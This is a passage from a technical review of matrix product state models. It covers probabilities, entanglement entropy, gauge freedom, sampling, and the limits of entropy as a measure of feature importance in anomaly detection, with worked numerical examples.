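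Take two features that nearly always match, with P(00) = P(11) = 0.495 and P(01) = P(10) = 0.005. If all amplitudes are positive, they are the square roots, 0.7036 and 0.0707. An MPS with χ = 2 gives exactly these amplitudes:

A₁⁰ = (0.7036, 0.0707), A₁¹ = (0.0707, 0.7036)
A₂⁰ = (1, 0)ᵀ, A₂¹ = (0, 1)ᵀ

The ᵀ turns a row into a column. For the record 01, the product is 0.7036 × 0 + 0.0707 × 1 = 0.0707, and its square is 0.005.

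### Training

Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, fit the matrices to a training set T by minimising the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/|T|) Σ ln P(v), summed over the records in T

Their algorithm comes from a method that physicists use to simulate chains of quantum particles.

1. Multiply two neighbouring tensors together to form one larger tensor.
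2. Calculate the gradient of the NLL with respect to its entries, and change them in the direction that lowers the NLL.
3. Split the result into two tensors again by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple products, each weighted by a number called a singular value.
4. Discard the products with the smallest singular values. The number that remain is the new bond dimension of that link.
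5. Move to the next pair, and sweep back and forth along the chain.

The fourth step lets each link grow or shrink to fit the data. In the two-feature example, the singular values are 0.774 and 0.633. Dropping the smaller one and rescaling would give all four records a probability of 0.25 and remove all dependence between the features from the model. A cap on χ therefore limits how much dependence an analyst can later find. Aizpurua and colleagues report that raising χ beyond about 150 on their computer logs improved detection only slightly and made training much longer.

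Han and colleagues first tested the method on 4 × 4 black-and-white images of either full-length vertical bars or full-length horizontal stripes. Only 30 of the 65,536 possible images fit this description. The MPS memorised the set, since its NLL came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the theoretical minimum, ln 30, and all of a million samples drawn from it were training images.

Memorisation is a drawback for most uses because it gives every record outside the training set a probability of zero. With handwritten digits, the risk depended on the amount of data. After training on 1,000 images, the NLL on test images fell to about 40.3 and then climbed quickly, while with 60,000 images it was still falling after 75 sweeps. An MPS trained on all 60,000 with χ capped at 500 had an average NLL of 24.2 on training images and 30.3 on test images, so a typical test image was about 450 times less probable than a typical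 training image. Probabilities can be calculated exactly from such a model, but they partly reflect which images were in the training set.

The size of a link is also a poor guide to the features next to it. Han and colleagues fed in the digits row by row. The pixels at the left and right edges are always white, but many links at those edges were large because they carry the dependence between one row and the next.

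### Probabilities by contraction

Z is a sum over d^N records, which looks as hard as writing out the full table. However, the terms share factors, so the computer can sum over one feature at a time. It starts with R₀ = 1 and calculates

R_k = Σ_v (A_k^v)ᵀ R_{k−1} A_k^v

for each feature in turn. Each R_k is at most a χ × χ matrix that summarises everything to its left, and the last one, R_N, is Z. Summing over shared indices in this way is called contraction. Valverde and colleagues give the cost as about Ndχ³ operations, which grows only linearly with the number of features.

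In the example, the first step gives

R₁ = [0.5 0.0995; 0.0995 0.5]

The second step adds the two diagonal entries, so Z = 1.

To calculate a marginal probability, we repeat the same calculation but keep only the term for each known feature's value instead of summing over all its values. Fixing the second feature at 0 picks out the top-left entry of R₁, so the probability that this feature is 0 is 0.5. Fixing both features at 0 gives 0.495. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such results, so if the second feature is 0, the first is also 0 with probability 0.495/0.5 = 0.99. This works for any combination of known and unknown features, wherever they lie in the chain.

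### Reduced density matrices and entropy

The reduced density matrix keeps more information than the marginal probabilities. Let a and a′ be two settings of the chosen features, and let b run over all settings of the others:

ρ(a, a′) = Σ_b Ψ(a, b) Ψ(a′, b) / Z

The diagonal entries, where a = a′, are sums of ordinary probabilities, so they are the marginals. Off the diagonal, the formula multiplies the amplitudes of two different records, which has no counterpart in a frequency table. To calculate the matrix, the computer contracts everything to the left and right of the chosen features and leaves the indices of those features open.

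For either feature in the example, ρ has 0.5 twice on its diagonal and 0.0995 off it. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.0995 = 0.5995 and 0.5 − 0.0995 = 0.4005. The von Neumann entropy is

S = −Σ λ ln λ = 0.673

where λ runs over the eigenvalues. Natural logarithms are usual in this literature, and with them a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 instead of 1 bit. Because ρ comes from a single set of amplitudes for all the features, S measures the entanglement between the chosen features and the rest, and physicists call it the entanglement entropy. It is zero if the amplitude splits into one factor for the chosen features and another for the rest. If a cut divides the chain into a left and a right part, S cannot exceed ln χ at that link.

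Ran and Su describe entanglement entropy as the information gained about one part of a system by learning the rest. Measured by classical mutual information, that gain is 0.637 in the example, slightly below the entanglement entropy. In *Information Perspective to Probabilistic Modeling*, Cheng, Chen and Wang (2017) compared mutual information with the second Rényi entropy and found numerically that either can be larger. The second Rényi entropy is closely related to von Neumann entropy and never exceeds it.

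Quantum mutual information applies the classical formula to von Neumann entropies:

I(A;B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

With only two features in the model, S(AB) is zero, so the quantum mutual information is 0.673 + 0.673 = 1.346. This is almost twice 0.693, the most information one yes-or-no feature can give about another. Quantum mutual information is useful for comparing pairs within a model, but it doesn't measure information about recorded data. An analyst can calculate the classical value from the diagonal of the same two-feature matrix.

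| Quantity | Value in the example | Approximate cost in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of one record | 0.7036 for 00 | Nχ² |
| Normalising constant Z | 1 | Ndχ³ |
| Marginal probability | 0.5 | Ndχ³ |
| Conditional probability | 0.99 for a match | Two sums of Ndχ³ |
| Von Neumann entropy of every single feature | 0.673 for each | Ndχ³ |
| Classical mutual information of one pair | 0.637 | Up to Nd²χ³ |
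| Quantum mutual information of one pair | 1.346 | Up to Nd³χ³ |

The computation is manageable only for small groups of features. The reduced density matrix of k features has d^k rows, so 20 scattered yes-or-no features would need a matrix with more than a million rows and columns. A block of features at one end of the chain is an exception, because the singular values at the cut give its entropy directly.

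For real-valued features, the sums over values become integrals. These stay simple if the encoding functions are orthonormal, meaning the integral of φⱼ(x)φₖ(x) is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. *A Matrix Product State Model for Simultaneous Classification and Generation* (Mossi, Žunkovič and Flouris, 2024) requires this, up to a constant factor, so that one MPS can both classify and generate. The cosine and sine encoding satisfies the condition for values from −1 to 1. Between 0 and 1, the usual range for pixels, the integral of the product of its two functions is about 0.32 rather than 0. *Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks* (Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer, 2025) uses polynomials that are orthonormal from 0 to 1. The density at a value x is then proportional to φ(x)ᵀρφ(x), so the diagonal of ρ alone no longer gives the probabilities of the feature's values.

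### Gauge freedom

Replacing A₁^v with A₁^v G and A₂^v with G⁻¹A₂^v, for any invertible matrix G, changes the tensors but not the model. Physicists call this gauge freedom. In the example, let G be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5. A₁⁰ changes from (0.7036, 0.0707) to (1.407, 0.035), and A₂⁰ from (1, 0)ᵀ to (0.5, 0)ᵀ, but their product is still 0.7036. A large entry in a tensor therefore doesn't indicate anything about the data.

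Like probabilities and entropies, reduced density matrices stay the same, as do the singular values at each link if calculated in a standard form. Reversing the signs of some amplitudes also leaves every probability the same, but it can change the reduced density matrices and therefore the entropies. Han and colleagues warn that an MPS probably develops different signs for different records during training, which may raise its entanglement unnecessarily.

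Gauge freedom also simplifies calculations. A canonical form is a choice of gauge in which the tensors on each side of a chosen centre contract to the identity matrix, so Z is the sum of the squared entries of the central tensor.

The same operations work on a tree tensor network, which places the features at the tips of a branching tree. Each tensor at the bottom combines two features, and each one higher up combines the outputs of two tensors below it. This shortens the longest path between two features, which for 1,024 features falls from 1,023 links in a chain to 18 in a balanced tree. Because a tree has no loops, it also has an exact canonical form, and Hohenfeld and colleagues adapted the training method for pairs of neighbouring tensors to trees. A two-dimensional grid would suit images better, but Han and colleagues note that exact contraction of a grid is intractable in general.

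Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks*, use gauge freedom to hide training data. They first show how a neural network's parameters can leak such data. In their simplest case, they train some networks on records where an irrelevant feature is always +1, and others on records where it is always −1. The gradient for the feature's weight equals the gradient for the bias (the added constant) in the first group and is its negative in the second. Training therefore drives the two groups towards different parameter values, and an attacker can tell them apart. The researchers also trained networks to predict the outcome of COVID-19 cases, with an irrelevant feature for whether the record's date was odd or even. They could tell from the parameters whether odd or even dates were more common in the training data.

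An MPS can be put in a canonical form that assigns the same tensors to every equivalent version of a model. The model's outputs fully determine these tensors, so an attacker who has them learns nothing that the outputs would not also reveal. The usual canonical forms, based on singular value decomposition, don't give this guarantee because they leave some gauge freedom.

The outputs can still leak information about the training data. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, tried to detect which groups of patients had been used to train models that predict the response to cancer immunotherapy. After they converted the models to MPS form and randomised the gauge, attacks on the parameters did no better than guessing, but attacks on the outputs could still recover some information. In a Born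 machine, the outputs include the probabilities of whole records, so anyone with full access can calculate the same marginals that make the model interpretable and use them to learn how common a value was in the training data, at least as far as the model has learned it.

### Sampling and the most probable input

An MPS can also generate new records from its distribution. Ferris and Vidal (2012) developed the method for quantum simulations in *Perfect Sampling with Unitary Tensor Networks*, and Han and colleagues use it for data. The computer draws the last feature from its marginal distribution, then works back along the chain, drawing each feature from its conditional distribution given the values already drawn. In the example, it draws 0 or 1 for the second feature with equal probability, then gives the first feature the same value with probability 0.99. In canonical form, drawing one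 sample takes about Nχ² operations for yes-or-no features.

Each sample is independent of the others and follows the model's distribution exactly. Many other generative models rely on Markov chain methods, which make small random changes to a record and accept or reject each one. Starting from 00 in the example, such a method would accept a change to a single feature only about 1% of the time (0.005/0.495), so it would stay at 00 for roughly 100 attempts before moving towards 11.

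Sampling also works when some features are fixed. Han and colleagues deleted parts of digit images and used the MPS to fill them in. The MPS restored missing columns almost exactly in training images, but when rows were missing, it sometimes produced a different digit, such as a 7 in place of a 1.

If one of the features is the class label, fixing it and sampling the other features gives samples from P(x|class). These samples are the closest counterpart to activation maximisation for an output class, and they need no added prior. They show typical members of the class as the model represents it, not the input with the highest score, and they don't show what a hidden unit responds to.

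Samples can also be hard to read. Han and colleagues trained an MPS on 1,000 digits, without labels and with χ capped at 800. Many samples had pen strokes and blank margins but were not recognisable as digits. Exact sampling adds no error, so these poor images are evidence about the model, whereas the search used to produce a feature visualisation might make it illegible.

Finding the single most probable input is much harder than sampling. Sidiropoulos, Karakasis and Konar (2022), in *Minimizing low-rank models of high-order tensors*, show that finding the smallest or largest entry of a tensor in MPS form is NP-hard, even when χ is 2. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Their proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers w₁, …, w_N can be split into two groups with equal sums.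 Let iₙ be 1 if wₙ goes into one group and 0 if it goes into the other, and define

T(i₁, …, i_N) = exp(2 Σ wₙ iₙ) + exp(2 Σ wₙ (1 − iₙ))

T is smallest when the two sums are as close as possible. Each exponential is a product of one factor per feature, so an MPS with χ = 2 can represent T. A fast method for finding the smallest entry of any MPS would therefore solve every partition problem.

The proof is written for the smallest entry, but it extends easily to the most probable record of a Born machine. Subtracting every entry from a large constant makes the smallest entry the largest, keeps all entries positive and raises χ only to 3. Squaring positive amplitudes preserves their order, so the largest entry is also the most probable record.

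These are worst cases, and a particular trained MPS may be easier. An analyst can fix all features but one, choose the most probable value for that feature, and repeat for the others until no single change raises the probability. Like gradient ascent on a neural network, this may stop at a local maximum. Even the most probable record can be unrepresentative. If 100 independent features each equal 1 with probability 0.6, the most probable record is all ones, although a typical record has about 60.

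### Tensor networks that are not Born machines

Not every tensor network in machine learning stores a distribution over records. Stoudenmire and Schwab trained an MPS as a classifier. They gave one tensor an extra index for the class label ℓ, so that the chain produces a score f^ℓ(x) for each class, and the class whose score has the largest absolute value is the prediction. Training minimised the squared error

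C = ½ Σₙ Σ_ℓ (f^ℓ(xₙ) − δₙ^ℓ)²

where δₙ^ℓ is 1 for the correct class of image n and 0 for the others. The classifier misread fewer than 1% of test digits.

The classifier's squared-error loss contains no normalising constant. In a Born machine, a large amplitude for a nonsensical image increases the normalising constant Z and so lowers the probability of every real image, which training penalises. The classifier is trained only on real images, so its amplitudes for other images can be large without increasing the loss. Its squared scores are therefore not probabilities of images, and the scores for one image need not add up to 1. An analyst can still calculate reduced density matrices and entropies from the classifier's tensors, but these describe how its weights couple the features, not how the features vary together in the data.

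A Born machine can also classify if it learns the label as an additional feature. The probability of class c for an input x is then Ψ(x, c)² divided by the sum of Ψ(x, c′)² over all classes c′. Mossi and colleagues instead train a classifier first, then make it generative by adding a stage modelled on generative adversarial networks, which is meant to make its samples more realistic and reduce the number of outliers.

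To compress a neural network, engineers replace a large weight matrix in one layer with a chain of small tensors, and Valverde and colleagues cite size reductions by factors of seven to forty. This chain differs even more from a matrix product state over input features, because its free indices refer to rows and columns of the weight matrix.

| Model | Squared entry of the full tensor | Marginals and conditionals | Entropies |
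|---|---|---|---|
| Born machine trained by NLL | Probability of a record, after division by Z | Probabilities in the learned distribution | Entanglement between features in the learned amplitudes |
| MPS classifier trained on squared error | Squared class score | Calculable, but not estimates of how common values are | Entanglement between features in the classifier's weights |
| Compressed neural layer | Squared neural weight | None for the input features | Related to how far the weight matrix can be compressed |

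An MPS can also imitate a neural network's function instead of compressing its weights. Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability*, build an MPS that approximates the outputs of a trained network. Its free indices again refer to input features, so an analyst can sum over the unknown ones. The meaning of these sums depends on the original function. If that function was a probability distribution over records, the sums approximate its marginals. If it was the probability of a disease given a patient's features, it contains no information about how common those features are, so the analyst has to supply their distribution to compute a meaningful average over patients.

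## Mathematical tests of entropy and probability as measures of importance

The probabilities and entropies of an MPS are exact, but they may not measure what an analyst wants to know. Small distributions are a good test of this because it is obvious which of their features matter. The numerical examples below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from experiments.

### Single-feature probabilities

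To explain why their model flags a log entry, Aizpurua and colleagues look at the probability of each feature's value and treat the low ones as responsible. They justify this with the formula

P(v) = P₁(v₁) × P₂(v₂) × ⋯ × P_N(v_N)

where each factor comes from the reduced density matrix of one feature. The formula holds only if the features are independent. Yet the same paper states that an MPS does not assume independence, and its results are incompatible with it. When Aizpurua and colleagues fix feature 21 at 0, the probability of the most common value of feature 1 rises from 0.54 to 0.78. If the formula were true, fixing one feature could not change the probabilities of another.

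The error can hide an anomaly completely. In the earlier two-feature example, where the features match 99% of the time, every value has a marginal probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25 and the NLL is 1.39 for every record. The true NLL is 0.70 for the common record 00 and 5.30 for the rare record 01, but the product gives both the same score. Averaged over all records, the product overstates the NLL by the mutual information of the two features, 0.637. The product is therefore least accurate when the features depend strongly on each other, which is when an MPS is most useful.

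Aizpurua and colleagues train their model on the correct NLL, which uses the whole amplitude, so the formula doesn't affect the trained model. But they also describe the anomaly score as the NLL of the product, and a score calculated that way would miss the record 01.

The chain rule gives an exact alternative:

P(v) = P(v₁) × P(v₂ | v₁) × P(v₃ | v₁, v₂) × ⋯

An MPS can compute every factor of a record's probability. For the record 01, the NLL is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.01 = 0.69 + 4.61 = 5.30, and feature 2 seems to cause nearly all of it. If we start with feature 2 instead, feature 1 gets the 4.61. Both splits are correct, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either. The 23 features in the cybersecurity model have about 2.6 × 10²² possible orders. Using the order of the MPS chain would be convenient, but the modeller chooses that order.

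Averaging over all orders removes the dependence on order and gives Shapley values in which v(S) is the NLL of the values in S alone, −ln P(v_S). Each feature of the record 01 gets ½(0.69 + 4.61) = 2.65. The more usual definition of v(S) averages the model's output over the absent features, which gives each feature 2.27 with conditional averaging or 1.15 with independent averaging. Those values add up to less because they cover only the amount by which the NLL exceeds an average.

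| Explanation of the record 01 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum (true NLL: 5.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probabilities | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Chain rule, feature 1 first | 0.69 | 4.61 | 5.30 |
| Chain rule, feature 2 first | 4.61 | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| Average over both orders | 2.65 | 2.65 | 5.30 |
| Each feature given the other | 4.61 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

The equal split is fair, but it hides the fact that only the combination of values in the record is unusual, not either value alone. An analyst could instead report the combination as a separate term, giving 0.69 for each feature and ln(0.25/0.005) = 3.91 for the pair. This split is exact and doesn't depend on the order of the features. With N features there can be up to 2^N − 1 terms, so in practice the analyst would have to stop at pairs or small groups.

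### Signs and phases

Entropy has a different problem, because reversing the signs of amplitudes can change it without changing any probability. Suppose two models of two yes-or-no features assign these amplitudes to the records 00, 01, 10 and 11:

Model A: ½ (1, 1, 1, 1)
Model B: ½ (1, 1, 1, −1)

Models A and B both give every record a probability of 0.25, so the features are independent fair coins. In model A, all four entries of either feature's reduced density matrix are 0.5. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the entropy is zero. In model B, the off-diagonal entry is ½ × ½ + ½ × (−½) = 0. The eigenvalues are both 0.5, so the entropy is ln 2, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no feature.

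| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each record | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Classical mutual information | 0 | 0 |
| Von Neumann entropy of each feature | 0 | 0.693 |
| Quantum mutual information | 0 | 1.386 |

*Lower bounds on entanglement entropy without twin copy* (Meurice, 2024) uses the state in model B to show that counts of measured outcomes can miss entanglement in a real quantum system. Someone interpreting a model of data could make the opposite mistake. From the entropy of model B, they could wrongly conclude that the features are as dependent as possible, when they are in fact independent. Model B's quantum mutual information is even higher than the 1.346 of the pair that matches 99% of the time.

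Aizpurua and colleagues define mutual information by the classical formula and then say it "can be rewritten as" the sum and difference of von Neumann entropies. For model B, the classical formula gives 0 and the von Neumann formula gives 1.386.

Training on the NLL can't distinguish the two models, since they give every record the same probability. It may also be unable to move from one to the other. As the amplitude of a training record approaches zero, its NLL goes to infinity, so training in small steps would tend to preserve the amplitude's initial sign. Two training runs could therefore reach the same distribution with different entropies. Han and colleagues' warning about signs that develop during training suggests this is a practical concern. A simple check would be to repeat the training from several random starts and compare the entropies.

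Cheng and colleagues note that the phase of the amplitude is irrelevant to modelling a dataset. That is correct, but it also means that the dataset can't determine any quantity that depends on the phase. Kappen (2020), in *Learning quantum models from quantum or classical data*, writes the freedom out explicitly. For data with distribution q(s), any amplitude of the form

ψ(s) = √q(s) × e^{iα(s)}

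gives the right probabilities, whatever angle α(s) is chosen for each record. A plus sign corresponds to an angle of 0 and a minus sign to an angle of π. Kappen set all the angles to zero in the learning experiments and left the best choice to future research.

### How far the entropy can stray

The distribution doesn't fix the entropy, but it does limit it. Divide all the features into two parts, A and B. Kappen proved that the classical mutual information between A and B is never more than the quantum mutual information, which for such a division is twice the von Neumann entropy of either part. Kappen also conjectured a bound half as large,

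I(A;B) ≤ S(A)

and found no exception among 1,000 random distributions over three yes-or-no variables, but could not prove it.

The conjecture is true, and the result it needs was already available. Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*, obtain the same inequality from a theorem that Wu, Poulsen and Mølmer published in 2009. Meurice obtains it from the Holevo bound, a limit on how much classical information anyone can extract from a quantum system. The argument is short:

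1. Suppose someone observes the values a of the features in A. The amplitudes Ψ(a, b), rescaled, then describe B completely. A part with its own complete set of amplitudes has zero von Neumann entropy.
2. The Holevo bound limits the information that a measurement of B can give about a to S(B) − Σ P(a) S(B|a), where S(B|a) is the entropy of B after a is observed.
3. Every S(B|a) is zero by the first step, so the limit is S(B), which equals S(A).

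Meurice gives an upper bound as well: the von Neumann entropy can't exceed the Shannon entropy of the same features. For a single feature, the two bounds together are

I(Xᵢ; all other features) ≤ S(Xᵢ) ≤ H(Xᵢ)

In the example where the features match 99% of the time, this gives 0.637 ≤ S ≤ 0.693, so the signs hardly affect S. For two independent fair coins, it gives 0 ≤ S ≤ 0.693, and models A and B attain the two bounds.

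A low entropy is therefore much better evidence than a high one. Aizpurua and colleagues report entropies below 0.2 for features 2, 9 and 15 and conclude that these are largely independent of the others. The lower bound supports this conclusion, at least as a statement about the model, since each feature can share at most 0.2 nats of information with the rest. They also conclude from high entropies that features 8, 12, 14 and 20 are strongly correlated with others, which may well be true, but the entropies alone can't establish it.

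Convy and colleagues derive the lower bound for encodings that turn different values of a feature into orthogonal vectors, as one-hot encoding does. For overlapping vectors, such as those that the cosine and sine encoding produces for similar shades of grey, they call it a useful heuristic rather than a rigorous bound. The bound also doesn't hold for the second Rényi entropy, which can be lower than the mutual information.

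Physicists have measured how loose the bound is in some systems. In a simulated chain of ten atoms, Meurice found that the mutual information between the two halves was typically about 20% below the entropy where the entropy was large, and further below it where the entropy was small. Konyshev and Mazurenko (2025), in *Estimating classical mutual information between quantum subsystems with neural networks*, calculated the ratio of entropy to mutual information for a model of 16 magnetic spins. The ratio was 1 in one phase and became large in strong magnetic fields, where both quantities approach zero at different rates. If the ratio varies as much between the features of a trained MPS, ranking them by entropy and by mutual information will give different orders.

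Saleh (2026), in *An interpretable closed form for entanglement entropy from bitstrings*, fitted a six-term formula to arrays of atoms whose exact entropies were available. The formula estimated entropy from outcome probabilities with an average error of 0.024 nats, compared with about 0.10 for mutual information alone. Its coefficients have to be refitted for other kinds of system, and Saleh notes that two states with the same outcome probabilities can differ in entanglement.

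The signs of the amplitudes can greatly change the entropy of a large group of features. Grover and Fisher (2014), in *Entanglement and the Sign Structure of Quantum States*, found that the Rényi entropies of order above 1 stay constant as the group grows for typical random states with only positive amplitudes, while the entropies of typical high-energy states, whose amplitudes vary in sign, grow in proportion to the size of the group. *Achieving the volume-law entropy regime with random-sign Dicke states* (2024) studies Dicke states, which are highly regular quantum states with positive amplitudes and entropy that grows only logarithmically. Adding random signs left every outcome probability unchanged but raised the entropy to values typical of states picked entirely at random.

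These are extreme cases for an MPS, because its bond dimension caps the entropy at every cut in the chain and training is unlikely to produce completely random signs. The effect on one yes-or-no feature also can't exceed ln 2. Still, the findings are a reason not to read the entropy of a large block of columns as a property of the data.

### Entropy and the choice of target

Even with the signs settled, a feature's entropy does not depend on which outcome an analyst wants to predict. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent fair coins and x₄ is a copy of x₃. Let the target y be the exclusive or (XOR) of x₁ and x₂, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Predicting y requires x₁ and x₂ but not x₃ or x₄.

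Each of the five variables has a von Neumann entropy of ln 2 because the other four determine it. For example, x₁ follows from x₂ and y, and x₃ follows from x₄. Kappen shows that in this situation the reduced density matrix is diagonal for any choice of phases, so its entropy equals the Shannon entropy. Changing the signs therefore can't help, and ranking by entropy gives the useless copied pair the same importance as the two variables that determine y.

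Classical mutual information between pairs does no better, because knowing only x₁ or only x₃ still leaves y equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Quantum mutual information does distinguish x₁ from x₃. With positive amplitudes, the reduced density matrix of x₁ and y has 0.25 in all four diagonal positions, like the classical table. It also has 0.25 off the diagonal between 00 and 11, because both occur when x₂ = 0, and between 01 and 10, because both occur when x₂ = 1. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the entropy of the pair is ln 2 and the quantum mutual information is ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 2 = ln 2. For x₃ and y, the off-diagonal entries are zero, the entropy of the pair is 2 ln 2, and the quantum mutual information is zero.

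| | x₁ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Classical mutual information with y | 0 | 0 |
| Quantum mutual information with y, positive amplitudes | 0.693 | 0 |
| Classical information about y that the feature adds when all others are known | 0.693 | 0 |

This favours the tensor network, because a matrix for two variables reveals a dependence that involves three, which no frequency table for the same two variables could do. The last row of the table shows that classical quantities can also find the dependence, but only if the analyst includes the other features. A model with 23 features has 253 pairs of features and 1,771 groups of three.

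Experiments by Kappen suggest the same. Kappen tested a Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model, in a version that learns only from the statistics of single variables and pairs. A quantum version also learned from their off-diagonal statistics. The task was parity, an extension of XOR to more variables, in which the product of ten variables, each +1 or −1, had to be positive. The quantum version reproduced the distribution almost perfectly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.00001, compared with 0.45 for the classical version.

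Kappen also trained the classical and quantum versions on all 256 yes-or-no functions of three inputs. The classical version got 104 completely right. The quantum version got 160 right when all inputs were equally common, and all 256 when one input value was suitably more common than the other. With equally common inputs, the quantum version failed on parity because the pairwise statistics are the same for even and odd parity. Likewise, a quantum mutual information of ln 2 between x₁ and y indicates that they are related but not how, because the value would be the same if y were 1 when x₁ and x₂ match.

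The result also depends on the signs of the amplitudes. If we reverse the sign for every record in which x₁ and x₃ are both 1, all probabilities stay the same, but the quantum mutual information between x₁ and y drops from ln 2 to zero. This measure could therefore fail to reveal the XOR if it is computed from an MPS with unfavourable signs. It couldn't falsely indicate a link between x₃ and y in this example, because their reduced density matrix is diagonal for any signs.

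### Rare values

Entropy can also be near zero for the feature that caused an alert. If we add to any model an independent feature that takes a rare value with probability 0.001, each appearance of that value adds −ln 0.001 = 6.9 to the NLL, more than the entire NLL of the record 01. The feature's entropy is exactly zero when the amplitudes are positive, because the feature is independent of the others, and with other signs it can't exceed the feature's Shannon entropy of 0.008.

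As the value becomes rarer, its contribution to the NLL grows without limit, while the feature's maximum possible entropy shrinks towards zero. The single-feature probability is the right measure here. Because the feature is independent, the contribution is 6.9 in every order of the chain rule, and the NLL-based Shapley value is also 6.9.

This situation is likely to be common in anomaly detection, where a column that hardly varies in normal operation may be the first to look odd during an attack. In the cybersecurity model, feature 2, the path of the parent process, is one of the three features with entropy below 0.2. Yet Aizpurua and colleagues single it out as helping to identify abnormal behaviour, because the average probability of its value falls from 0.87 in benign events to 0.03 in attacks.

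### Possible remedies

The obvious way to fix the signs is to make every amplitude the positive square root of the corresponding probability. The distribution then determines all the entropies, and a feature has zero entropy if and only if it is independent of the rest. Convy and colleagues define their ideal model this way.

Positive amplitudes are also a cautious choice for yes-or-no features because they give the lowest entropy that the distribution allows. The distribution fixes the diagonal of such a feature's reduced density matrix, and the entropy falls as the off-diagonal entry grows. That entry is a sum of products of amplitudes, so it is largest when none of the products is negative. *Many-body Localization Transition in Rokhsar-Kivelson-type wave functions* (2015) goes further and states that random signs can only increase the entanglement entropy of a strictly positive state.

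That rule can fail for von Neumann entropy when a feature has more than two values and someone chooses the signs deliberately. Let two features i and j each take the values 1, 2 and 3, with P(i, j) = (i − j)²/12. The positive amplitudes are proportional to |i − j| and give each feature an entropy of 0.80. Amplitudes proportional to i − j, half of them negative, give 0.69. (Some amplitudes here are zero, but making them slightly positive would barely change either figure.)

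The same example shows that fixing the signs can increase the bond dimension needed. An MPS with bond dimension 2 can represent i − j, however many values the features have. The absolute value |i − j| needs a bond dimension equal to the number of values, so 100 for features with 100 values. *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling* similarly proves that some distributions over 2N yes-or-no variables need a bond dimension of only 2 if amplitudes can be complex, but at least N if they must all be real.

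An analyst can avoid this cost by leaving the trained model alone and calculating what its entropy would be with positive amplitudes. The required matrix is

ρ⁺(a, a′) = average of √( P(a | b) × P(a′ | b) )

where b stands for the values of all the other features in records drawn from the model. The only error comes from the finite number of samples. With the same samples, though, the analyst could simply estimate the classical mutual information between the feature and all the others, as H(Xᵢ) minus the average entropy of P(Xᵢ | b). It is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on signs at all. The von Neumann entropy keeps the advantage of needing no samples.

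The natural way to supply the missing target is to use the label, as Aizpurua and colleagues do when they compare average probabilities in benign events and attacks. This comparison can identify features whose typical values differ between the two classes, but it would show no difference for x₁ in the XOR example, because x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of y.

If the MPS includes the label as a feature, an analyst can calculate how much information each other feature adds about the label once all the rest are known. This works when the label is the XOR of two features but, like permutation importance, it can miss duplicated features. If the label equals x₃ and x₄ is a copy of x₃, neither adds any information once the other is known.

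All these methods also need labels, which may be scarce. The cybersecurity dataset contains only 1,007 incident-related events out of 674,704. Because the detector trains only on benign events, its entropies can't show which features are associated with attacks.

A defender of entropy could also stop calling it a measure of importance and treat it purely as a description of the model. Aizpurua and colleagues come close to this when they call it a measure of "contextual interdependencies". Most of the objections would then no longer apply. The entropy of a block at one end of the chain is a property of the amplitudes, and it helps show how large a bond dimension the model needs at the block's boundary.

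Even so, a description of the model may reveal little about the data. Convy and colleagues consider a state that adds up N training records with equal weight. The entropy between two moderately large blocks of features is then close to ln N, whatever the true distribution. For 60,000 training images, the entropy would be about 11.0, which would mainly reflect the number of images.

### Causation

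None of these quantities can establish causation. Two features could match 99% of the time for at least three reasons. Feature 1 might be random and feature 2 a copy of it with 1% errors, or the reverse. Or a third factor that isn't in the log might determine feature 1 exactly and feature 2 with 1% errors.

All three mechanisms produce the same four probabilities, so they would produce the same training data, but they differ when someone intervenes. If an administrator forces feature 1 to be 0, the probability that feature 2 is 0 becomes 0.99 under the first mechanism and stays at 0.5 under the other two. An MPS trained on the log gives a conditional probability of 0.99 whichever mechanism produced the data. Entropy and mutual information don't show the direction either, because the two features have equal entropy and mutual information is symmetric.

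Aizpurua and colleagues write that conditional probabilities show how the state of one feature "influences" that of another, and describe fixing feature 21 and observing its effect on feature 1. But fixing an index in an MPS only selects the records that have that value. It doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed the value in a running system.

An MPS could still help with causal questions if the analyst already knew enough about the system. Suppose the columns z contain every common cause of x₁ and x₂, and x₁ doesn't affect any of them. The probability of x₂ after an intervention that sets x₁ is then

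P(x₂ | set x₁) = Σ_z P(z) × P(x₂ | x₁, z)

For example, let z be a fair coin, and let x₁ and x₂ each match z 90% of the time, independently of each other. Among records with x₁ = 1, 82% also have x₂ = 1 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The formula correctly gives 50%, because x₁ has no effect on x₂. An MPS can supply both factors in the sum exactly, but the joint distribution does not show whether z is a common cause or, say, a consequence of x₁. Determining this requires an experiment or an understanding of how the system works.

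## Experiments on whether feature visualisations can be trusted

A feature visualisation should help people understand what a hidden unit responds to. Researchers can test this by showing people the visualisation and asking them to predict how the unit will respond to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a simple measure of the benefit:

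utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction matters because people can often guess fairly well with no explanation at all.

### Predicting what a unit will do

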